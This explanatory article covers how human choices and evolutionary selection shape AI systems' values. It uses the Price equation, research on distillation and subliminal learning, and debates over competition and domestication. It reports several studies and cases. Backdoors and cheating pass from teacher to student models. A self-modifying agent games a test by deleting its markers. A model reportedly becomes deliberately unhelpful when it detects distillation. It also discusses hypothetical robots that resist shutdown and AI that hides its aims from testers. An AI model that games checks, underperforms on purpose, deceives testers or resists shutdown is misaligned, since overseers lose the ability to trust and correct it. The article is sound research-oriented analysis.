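# Selection pressure on AI systems: how far human incentives and norms can shape their values

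## What it means for AI systems to be selected

Selection pressure on AI systems is the combined effect of all the factors that determine which systems people keep, copy and pay for. Developers release new versions of a model and retire old ones, businesses switch suppliers, users drop one chatbot for another, and regulators keep some products off the market. If the systems that spread through these choices behave differently from those that decline, and their successors resemble them, the typical behaviour of AI systems shifts over time, whether or not anyone intended it. Researchers who study this process take most of their theory from evolutionary biology, and they disagree about how far people can steer it.

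Two chatbot assistants might cost the same and know the same things, but respond differently to a weak business plan. One flatters the user by praising the plan, while the other candidly points out that the sums don't work. If enough users prefer the praise, the flattering assistant grows faster. Its developer earns more, rents more computing power and builds the next version on the current one, while the candid assistant's developer has less to spend. A year later, a larger share of all conversations runs on a system that flatters because of the users' choices, though neither company made its assistant more flattering.

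Someone who dislikes this result has two kinds of remedy. The first is direct alignment, which means changing a model's dispositions by training, instruction or design. For example, the developer could retrain the flattering assistant to be candid, or give it new instructions. The second is indirect steering, which leaves the models as they are and changes which of them spread. A large employer could refuse to buy assistants that fail a test of candour, or reviewers could rate flattering assistants lower. The two overlap in practice, because a developer who is about to lose a large customer will probably retrain the model, and because training is itself a form of selection.

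"Values" here means an AI system's stable dispositions to favour some outcomes or ways of acting over others, judged by what the system does, with no claim about inner experience. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly defines values as "systematic preferences" and traces those of living things to selection. For example, an animal with an inbuilt dislike of bitterness spits out a berry that might otherwise poison it. Heylighen argues that language models have no such drives, because they take their goals from users' prompts and absorb human values from the text they learn from. On this view, there is little reason to fear that they secretly want to survive or dominate.

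Even if Heylighen is right about drives, the flattering assistant still spreads, because it doesn't have to want anything to do so. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates this with the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. The fluke has no plan or malice. The behavior spread because flukes that did this left more descendants.

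### The history of the idea

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, who suggested that usefulness to people had played the same part among machines as natural selection had among plants and animals. Butler described the watch as a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and one that might yet drive clocks extinct. He expected machines to become the superior race but to treat people kindly, since they would still rely on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. (The letter then ends, rather abruptly, by calling for the destruction of every machine.)

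In *Artificial Life*, a 1990 Los Alamos report published as a book chapter in 1991, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his co-author Alletta Belin predicted that artificial organisms able to reproduce and evolve would appear within fifty to a hundred years. They thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. At first, people would edit the organisms' "genomes" for commercial ends, much as carmakers revise blueprints. Later, the organisms might edit their own. People would therefore set the organisms' innate drives at the outset, but perhaps only then, so Farmer and Belin wanted them to act early.

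Interest revived in 2023, when Hendrycks argued in a paper that competition between companies and between militaries would favour selfish AI systems. Formal models followed. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) open with Butler's remark about kindness and ask under what conditions dependence on people would lead AI systems to benefit them.

### Lewontin's three conditions

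Selection needs surprisingly little to get going. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three principles:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form or behaviour.
- Differential fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in the relevant respect.

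While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Lewontin pointed out that the argument specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. The argument doesn't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other. By the same reasoning, the two assistants are under selection even if both gain users every month.

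AI systems easily meet the conditions for selection. Hendrycks notes that companies, armies and private users all want models adapted to their own needs, which produces variation, and that developers copy or imitate some systems more than others. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they usually reuse architectures, data and training environments that worked before, which provides heredity.

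Lewontin required fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that it is enough for the trait to be heritable. If tall parents have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's success after that. Flattery could likewise become more common in AI systems this year even if users tire of it next year.

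Godfrey-Smith also drops some authors' requirement that variation be random. Without that requirement, AI systems can evolve by selection even if engineers design every variant, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. He also thinks biological theory has little use for a sharp line between natural and artificial selection, but who controls the copying matters to anyone hoping to steer the process.

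Removal alone is a borderline case of selection. If a regulator bans a flattering assistant, the average assistant immediately becomes more candid, but nothing has reproduced. Godfrey-Smith treats this kind of culling as only part of evolution by selection, and it leaves open what the survivors' successors will be like.

### Fitness and lineage

A system's fitness is how many copies, or how much computing power, its variant has in the next generation compared with its rivals. Fitness measures spread, so a fitter system is not necessarily better or safer. A lineage is a line of systems that inherit traits from one another, such as a model family and the versions other people derive from it.

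Any calculation with these ideas requires defining an individual and a generation. Lo and Zhao define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several individuals. By that measure, a model that a few firms run around the clock may be fitter than a popular app with many occasional users. They define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so between 25 and 120 cycles fit into one human generation. The environment includes markets, law, the supply of energy and hardware, and the human population.

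The length of the cycle also affects how fast a lineage grows. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each individual has two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. Yet the faster type doubles daily, while the slower one grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day. The same holds for release schedules. A lineage that grows by a fifth per cycle roughly doubles in a year if its cycle lasts three months, but grows by only a fifth if its cycle lasts twelve.

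### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us when to expect change, but not how much. For that, biologists use an equation that George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait, such as the rate at which an assistant flatters, and w is the factor by which that assistant's numbers grow from one generation to the next. A bar and E both mark an average over the population. Δz without a bar is the difference in the trait between a system and its successor.

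The term with the covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection between systems. It is positive when assistants that flatter more also grow more, negative when they grow less, and zero when flattery and growth have no overall association. The term with E(wΔz) measures what biologists call transmission, which is how far successors differ from their predecessors within each lineage, with fast-growing lineages counting for more. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives the same equation multiplied through by w̄.

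Each lineage counts toward the new average in proportion to its growth, so the new average is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄, because E(wz)/w̄ − z̄ equals Cov(w, z)/w̄.

An invented example shows how the two parts work. Two assistants start with 100 copies each. When the honest answer would be unwelcome, one flatters 60% of the time and the other 20%, so the average rate is 0.40. Over one cycle, the flattering assistant grows by a factor of 1.2, to 120 copies, while the candid one stays at 100, a growth factor of 1.0. The new average is (120 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.2)/220, or about 0.418. In the equation, the covariance is 0.02 and the average growth factor is 1.1, so selection adds 0.02/1.1, or about 0.018.

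Suppose both developers also retrain their assistants during the cycle, cutting each rate by 0.1. The transmission part is then −0.1, the net change is about −0.082, and the average falls to about 0.318. In that cycle, retraining lowers the average more than five times as much as the users' taste for flattery raises it.

But developers have to keep retraining to outweigh users' preference for flattery. If they retrain once and then stop, the two assistants flatter at rates of 0.5 and 0.1 from then on. If users keep favouring the more flattering one by the same margin, the average is back at 0.40 by the end of the sixth cycle and keeps climbing towards 0.5. Holding the average at 0.40 from the start would have taken a much smaller cut, a little under 0.02, but in every cycle.

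Direct alignment therefore acts mainly on the transmission term of the equation, while indirect steering acts mainly on the covariance term. If a purchasing rule reverses the growth factors, so that the candid assistant grows by a factor of 1.2 and the flattering one does not grow, the average drops from 0.40 to about 0.382 without any retraining. The effect is small in a single cycle, but it recurs for as long as the rule stays in force and the two assistants still differ.

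That last condition limits indirect steering. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait. In the example, the slope is 0.5 and the variance is 0.04. If both assistants flattered at a rate of 0.4, the variance would be zero, and no purchasing rule could select a more candid assistant until someone built one. Selection between the original two, which flatter at rates of 0.2 and 0.6, also cannot move the average outside that range unless new variants appear.

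### What the equation leaves open

Price meant the idea to apply well beyond biology. In *The Nature of Selection*, written in about 1971 and published after his death, he counted the rise and fall of firms and products as selection, and included choices by intelligent agents as well as the action of natural forces (Price, 1995). The essay also contains a warning against reading a covariance as a cause. A prospector who picks up rocks because he sees gold in them will also collect silver if the two metals occur together, even if he never looked for it. Likewise, the flattering assistant might owe its growth to faster replies. The covariance between flattery and growth would then be the same as if flattery had caused the growth, but making the assistant candid would not lose it any users.

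Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, true by the definitions of its terms. It therefore does not forecast anything either. Some critics find it empty for that reason, and van Veelen and colleagues have compared it to a footballer's answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that someone who is only now learning the game needs to be told exactly that. This seems a fair defence of the equation, but predicting which assistants will spread is harder, because it requires knowing what users, buyers and regulators respond to and whether they will keep responding to it.

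The transmission part includes an easily overlooked growth factor, so a changed trait affects the next generation only if the individuals carrying it reproduce. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* gives the example of very sick individuals who would pass on a strongly altered trait if they reproduced, but who never do and so have no effect on the next generation. Similarly, a developer who trains an admirably candid model but finds no users for it does not change the next generation of assistants.

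The two parts can also cancel out. Godfrey-Smith reports an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which a population of twelve varies in wealth, the richer members have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable, with a coefficient of 0.74. But offspring tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, so the next generation is identical to the last. Similarly, if the flattery rate holds steady from one release to the next, users may not care about flattery, or they may reward it heavily while developers train it back out each time.

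## How traits pass from one AI system to the next

AI systems have no single equivalent of genes, which carry most of what living things inherit. A new model can inherit traits from another model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its responses), from text that another model wrote, from a rival's product or from written instructions. These channels differ in what they copy, how accurately they copy it and who introduces variation.

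| Channel | What passes on | How faithfully | Who introduces variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned derivatives | The weights | Exactly at first, then altered | Whoever adapts the model |
| Distillation | Behaviour visible in a model's output, and sometimes more | Partly, and best between close relatives | Whoever picks the questions, the student and the training method |
| AI-written training text | Style, habits and ideas about how AI behaves | Loosely, from many sources at once | Publishers of the text and developers who filter it |
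| Copying rivals | Skills and features | As far as access allows | The copying developer |
| Prompts, memories and constitutions | The wording | Exactly, until someone edits it | Developers, users or the agents themselves |

### Fine-tuned derivatives of open models

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can then download a model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The new model starts as an exact copy, so it keeps any disposition that the extra training doesn't change.

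*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the resulting family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants in a tree spanning five generations, although only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. The longest lines on the site ran to nearly 40 generations.

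Researchers measured resemblance by comparing the descriptions that developers attach to their models, such as the licence, task and languages. Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, because two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, while each would differ from the parent by only one. People who adapt a model must therefore tend to change it in the same ways.

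Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive ones, sometimes in possible breach of the parent's licence. The listed task changed in 23% of cases. Derivatives listed fewer languages than their parents and drifted towards English alone. Their documentation was about half as long as their parents', and in about 30% of cases it contained phrases that mark automatically generated text.

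Laufer and colleagues attribute these drifts to market pressure and developers' habits. In the Price equation, though, a change between parent and derivative counts as transmission, and it can go against what users select. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which weighted models on the same site by downloads, found that open-use licences were losing share to licences with acceptable-use policies. Both findings can be true if many people relax the licence on their derivatives while most users download models that keep the restrictions.

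None of this measures values, because a licence is just a label that someone types in. A model's dispositions are stored in its weights and may persist when the label changes. They may also change unintentionally. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning models on a narrow task made them misbehave much more broadly.

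### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher". The student does not receive the teacher's weights, but it can learn the teacher's behaviour rather well. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that was 40% smaller than its teacher and kept 97% of its performance.

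An AI model that learns skills from another can also pick up its dispositions. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers made one version of a teacher model more accepting of harm and another more averse to it, then had student models learn ordinary tasks from each. When the teacher was Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, all three student models shifted towards the disposition of the version that taught them. Results were less consistent for other pairings of teacher and student.

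Some traits pass more easily than others. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied backdoors, which are hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher models refused almost every request that contained the trigger. Student models trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, while those trained on the teachers' full probabilities for each next word picked up substantially more. A sample of text contains many examples of a broad habit but may contain hardly any of a rare one.

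One round of distillation can also move several traits in different directions. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to 10.50% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models also gave more toxic answers (20.28% compared with 17.72%), but they leaked private information less often in one extraction test (49.70% compared with 96.53%). Because these figures don't compare the distilled models with their teacher, some of the differences may come from the training method rather than inheritance.

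### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another through text unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a student model, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student now often answers "cats".

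Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per trait. In one of the stronger cases, the share of a Qwen student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting with the same weights. An adjustment that makes the student produce the teacher's numbers then also tends to push it towards the teacher's other traits. In their experiments, a liking for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which starts from different weights.

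Later work has found that a close relationship between teacher and student models matters a great deal for passing on a trait, but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small open models that differ in known ways, and counted the students that showed the trait more strongly than every untreated control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two shared their starting weights but had seen their training data in a different order, 47% passed, with a median gain of 6.0 points. When the starting weights differed too, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The medians exclude students that failed, so they overstate the typical effect between models with different starting weights.

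Tang and colleagues also looked for what carries the trait. They counted how often a teacher used each number, then filled new lists with numbers drawn at random in the same proportions. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So a teacher's preference for an animal can change how often it writes particular numbers, and a student that learns those frequencies picks up some of the preference.

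Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. When they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, the effect faded if the add-on was too small or too large. It vanished when they trained all the weights instead. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% once the researchers removed the instructions it had seen in training. But Tang and colleagues got the effect when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it can't be purely a product of LoRA.

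Traits other than a favourite animal can also pass from teacher to student this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment and trained students on its number lists. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students that learned from an unsteered teacher, or from one steered at random, cheated in at most 7.3%. In another test, a student trained on a letter-counting expert's answers to unrelated questions improved its own letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In every experiment, the student stayed below its teacher.

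Dubiński and colleagues passed a backdoor from a teacher model to a student model. The backdoor was a rule to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The student did so on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never when the name was a man's. It had learned from the teacher's probabilities, which fits the finding that backdoors pass poorly through text alone.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separated the effects of the teacher and the data, and found that the teacher determines the direction of a student's change and the data determines its size. Checking the training text for objectionable content may therefore not keep a teacher's values out of the student, especially if the two share a base model.

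### AI-written text in training data

Models also inherit traits from systems that nobody chose as teachers. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues use 5.1 million pages sampled since 2019 to estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of crawlable web pages by August 2026. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The web is the largest source of training data, though the share in that data may differ because developers filter what they collect. Visokay and colleagues conclude that older models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones.

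Training text about AI can shape a model's dispositions as well as its style. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data, and then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. Adding documents about misbehaving systems raised it to 51%, and removing most discussion of AI lowered it to 31%.

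All four models then went through the same further training in safety and helpfulness. When the prompt asked for good behaviour, the model that had read about well-behaved systems still chose badly only 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. Other AI models had written the added documents, so text from one set of models changed the dispositions of another. But the researchers produced these documents for the experiment, with thousands for each scenario, and such text is far less concentrated on the web.

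A trait can pass this way by accident inside a single company. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers higher if they mentioned these creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

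In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the personality that had caused the habit, but GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. The company found many mentions of the creatures in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and says that models' rewarded answers had ended up back in the training data. It has since dropped the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the source.

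### Developers copying rivals

Distillation can also pass a trait from one company's lineage of models to another's, much as bacteria can acquire genes from unrelated bacteria. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract the capabilities of its model Claude. It later accused Alibaba of a campaign of 28.8 million conversations, according to Techzine.

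American companies may also train their models on the output of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a newspaper's claim that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data for its own model.

A company can undermine attempts to copy its model. Techzine reports that Claude Fable 5 conceals its reasoning and becomes deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt at distillation. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's estimate that this reduces harvested data by around 90% to 99%. The article adds that the allegations about Astra, an OpenAI model, rest largely on anonymous sources.

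It's unclear how much of Claude's character was copied along with its skills. The developer doing the copying chooses the questions, and presumably asks mostly about coding and reasoning. Subliminal transfer between unrelated models is weak, which suggests that little of Claude's character would pass to the copy that way. But the student models in *Imprinting* picked up their teacher's attitude to harm from its answers to ordinary tasks.

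### Prompts, memories and constitutions

Written instructions are the easiest trait to copy, since an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) can give its successor an exact copy of a prompt, a file of notes or a written constitution. They are also the easiest trait to lose, because how the successor acts on the text depends on its own training.

GPT-5.5 had a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI had already trained the model, so it added a line to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to stop this. Every copy of Codex then carried the line. But OpenAI also published a short command that deletes it, and because the habit is still in the weights, the model can then start mentioning goblins again.

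Agents can introduce the variation themselves, as in experiments that evolve constitutions for agents on simulated farms. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. One descendant earned a perfect score on a test for fabricated tool use by removing the markers the test relied on, and its own descendants could inherit that change.

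### Selection, learning and self-directed search

Lo and Zhao compare how quickly a population adapts under three kinds of inheritance. In Darwinian evolution, individuals keep the behaviour they inherit, so the population changes only when some lineages outgrow others. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one before learning further.

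In the model, the environment takes one of two states in each generation, and each individual picks one of two actions. Only those whose action suits the state reproduce. A lineage that always picks the same action eventually dies out, so the best it can do is to divide its members in proportion to the odds. If the first state has probability p and a share f of the lineage picks the matching action, the growth it loses per generation is

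R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is zero when f equals p. The authors then move p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new odds, and the rest are still adapted to the old ones, at a cost of about 0.081 per generation.

Removing 99% of that loss takes about 145 generations under Darwinian evolution. It takes 22 generations if learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap in each one, and 6.2 if each individual also tries one variant that closes up to half of the gap. With ten variants, it takes 3.9. At three months to a year per generation, selection alone would take 36 to 145 years, and agents that try a single variant would take one and a half to six years. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since the learning rates are assumed.

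Darwinian selection is slow mostly because the rare lineage that is already adapted has to grow from almost nothing, which takes roughly ln(10,000)/0.081, or 114 generations. If no lineage started with the right behaviour, selection would never produce it, because the model has no mutation. Learners don't need a well-adapted minority, but with these numbers, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation.

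Fine-tuning and distillation are broadly Lamarckian, since a model passes on the changes made by its training. Human engineers who redesign a model act much like an agent that tries several versions and keeps the one that tests best. Searching this way speeds up improvement only if the test is right. Lo and Zhao show that an agent with a faulty evaluator approaches the wrong behaviour just as quickly, and that trying more variants only gets it there sooner.

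Selection can still correct the error if a well-adapted lineage survives, but it works slowly when the error is small. By their formula, if the evaluator aimed at 0.55 instead of 0.60, selection would correct the error at about a sixteenth of the ordinary Darwinian speed.

### How inheritance limits selection

Human choices can build up a value over many generations only if successors keep it. In the earlier example, users' taste for flattery raised the average rate from 0.40 to about 0.418 in one cycle. Suppose instead that each successor keeps only half of its predecessor's distance from the old average, so that the new versions flatter at 0.5 and 0.3 rather than 0.6 and 0.2. The average then rises only to about 0.409. If successors kept none of the difference, the average would stay at 0.40 however much users enjoyed the praise. Likewise, if a buyer rewards candour that depends on a prompt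 and the next version drops that prompt, the better behaviour lasts only one cycle.

Copying between lineages also weakens selection, because it makes them more alike. If the flattering assistant's developer distils the candid one and halves the gap between them, the variance in candour falls to a quarter, and so does the selection pressure from any given user preference. Lo and Zhao find the same effect in their Lamarckian population, where selection fades as the lineages grow alike and the long-run speed of adaptation depends only on learning. A buyer who wanted candour may be happy with this, since candour has spread. But the developer who paid to create it loses the advantage that was meant to reward the effort, and has less reason to try again.

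How far buyers can choose AI systems by their values therefore depends on which traits pass between lineages. Developers work hard to copy the skills of each other's systems. If values pass less readily than skills, rival systems could be about equally capable but treat people differently, and buyers could choose the treatment they prefer without giving up much capability. If values are copied along with skills, or if every developer's training data contains the same AI-written text, buyers will have less choice.

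## Breeding or open competition: who controls which AI systems are copied

A trait can pass faithfully from one model to the next and still disappear if nobody copies the models that carry it. At present, people nearly always decide what to copy. This is breeder selection, in which humans set the criteria and control the copying, as they do with rabbits in a hutch. In open selection, systems spread by their own success, like rabbits loose in Australia, and no one controls the copying. Researchers disagree about which of these the AI industry resembles and how easily one could turn into the other.

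### Why competition might favour selfish AI

Hendrycks starts from the claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may come to dominate AI development. He calls a system selfish if it acts in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, regardless of its intent. Under this broad definition, an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless often already counts as selfish.

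The second claim rests on a scenario in which firms and armies hand work to AI because it is cheaper, then stop checking the results after months without a mistake. For example, a company whose AI has written good adverts from detailed briefs for a year starts asking it just for a new campaign, and later gives it a bank account and the power to hire. Rivals that delegate less fall behind. As people make fewer of the decisions, competition has more influence over which AI systems are copied. If AI systems start developing their own successors, several generations could pass within minutes.

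Hendrycks expects this competition to favor less scrupulous agents. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has every option the first has, plus a few more, so it will generally do better. Even if some developers build altruistic systems, he expects others to build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

But extra options help an agent only if using them leaves it better off. Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule, and inspectors catch it with probability p and impose a loss of L. On average, the agent benefits only if g is greater than pL. Courts, auditors and customers can raise p or L, so this step of the argument assumes weak enforcement as well as competition.

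Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that altruism can evolve in animals when it benefits relatives or when the helper gets something back, directly or through its reputation. Hendrycks doubts that either mechanism would protect people from AI systems that outperform them at everything, because such systems are not our kin and would eventually have little to gain from our help. He compares mixed groups of humans and advanced AIs to a jury of adults and toddlers, in which the toddlers would not improve the decisions.

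However, in one of Hendrycks's own examples, competition that no one controlled gave people a better browser. Google's Chrome displaced Microsoft's Internet Explorer because users found the older browser slow, unstable and insecure. Hendrycks accepts that being useful helps a product spread, but adds that merely appearing useful does too. Whether useful products spread further than those that only appear useful depends on how well users can tell the difference.

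### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen could not see why the argument led to such pessimism, and asked for a formal model. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* points out that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and suggests building one before announcing a probability of doom above 80%. Cowen wanted the model to include two assumptions.

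People will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. Most employers don't look for ruthless staff, though some buyers might want a ruthless assistant. People can also use what economists call a principal–agent contract, in which one party pays another according to results. In theory, such a contract can get the best possible work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk. If the AI dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat, and if it shirks altogether, people will stop investing in it.

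The assumption about pleasing people doesn't depend on the AI's motives, since a system can spread by pleasing people without wanting to. The contract, however, works only if the system responds to payment. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model, in which humans and AI depend on each other, partly provides what Cowen asked for.

### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but object that Hendrycks reaches his conclusion about selfishness by changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them too. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, where no one is choosing. Hendrycks sets aside the distinction between blind and deliberate selection in an appendix, saying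 it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

They borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Instead of asking whether a process is Darwinian, Godfrey-Smith places it in a "Darwinian space", with a dimension for each respect in which it can be more or less so. Paradigm cases, such as a population of wild animals, sit in one region. Marginal cases sit elsewhere. Empires, for instance, grow at different rates but have no clear moment of reproduction, and most computer viruses copy themselves without varying. AI development differs from the paradigm on several of the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss:

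| Dimension | Paradigm Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of changes | Undirected mutation | Largely engineers who can partly predict the effects |
| Lines of descent | A branching tree | A tangle, because firms copy one another |
| Selection | Blind | Deliberate choices by developers, buyers and regulators |

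They consider the last row the most important. Even if all the variation were random, an intelligent selector would change what spreads. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, because they often keep dogs that bite people from breeding.

A population is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Cats qualify only in part, since most choose their own mates. AI systems qualified fully when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. But Boudry and Friederich warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe". Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to be lethal while controlling every copy.

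In their view, competition between firms does not by itself end domestication. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish crashes. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the lawsuits contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, contrary to early predictions.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, because it has far more uses and its inner workings are obscure. They add that breeders long worked without any knowledge of genes, though sometimes with bad results, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Airlines are also an imperfect comparison, because plane crashes become public, while a user may never find out that advice given in a pleasant tone was bad.

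The people doing the selecting may also have little foresight. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to, for instance by keeping their favourite animals. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, Darwin found that unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication. Users who prefer a flattering assistant are selecting unconsciously. Together they control which assistants are copied, but none of them has chosen the result. So human control of reproduction can rule out blind selection and still produce assistants that nobody would have designed.

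An intelligent system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is close to circular, since a system with something selfish to hide must already be selfish. A Darwinian account would have to show the deception building up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair demand, but the process can start without any selfish aim. If some variants happen to behave slightly better when a test is recognisable, and developers keep whatever passes, that difference can grow.

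Boudry and Friederich's reassurance would not hold if AI systems began copying themselves without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that systems that "go feral" in this way could be gravely dangerous. They cite a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army shuts millions of robots inside a walled jungle to fight for control of the factory that builds them. The winners reproduce, and after enough generations one would expect robots that resist being switched off. However, superintelligent systems that had escaped human control might plan their own development rather than leave it to blind selection, and people might be no better off.

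### What machine learning selects

Eric Drexler reaches a similar conclusion in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) by looking at what developers select. In nature, selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so self-preservation underlies all its other traits. In machine learning, Drexler explains, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and data. Developers keep the settings that reduce errors on a task and don't select for the survival of any individual system.

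Training also wastes less than evolution does. An animal that dies before reproducing contributes nothing to the next generation, whereas the training algorithm uses each failed intermediate state of a model to work out how to adjust it. It is also often unclear what would count as the surviving individual. One product may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and many copies of a system may share updates drawn from the experience of all of them. Knowledge and habits can then continue without any single entity surviving.

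Drexler expects systems shaped this way to be responsive, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task and otherwise do nothing. He lists some exceptions. Models learn from text by and about people who want to live and gain power, and can reproduce those patterns when the context suggests them. Goal-directed behaviour can also come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and from economic pressure on companies that rely on AI. Drexler regards these as risks of particular designs and conditions, which people can change.

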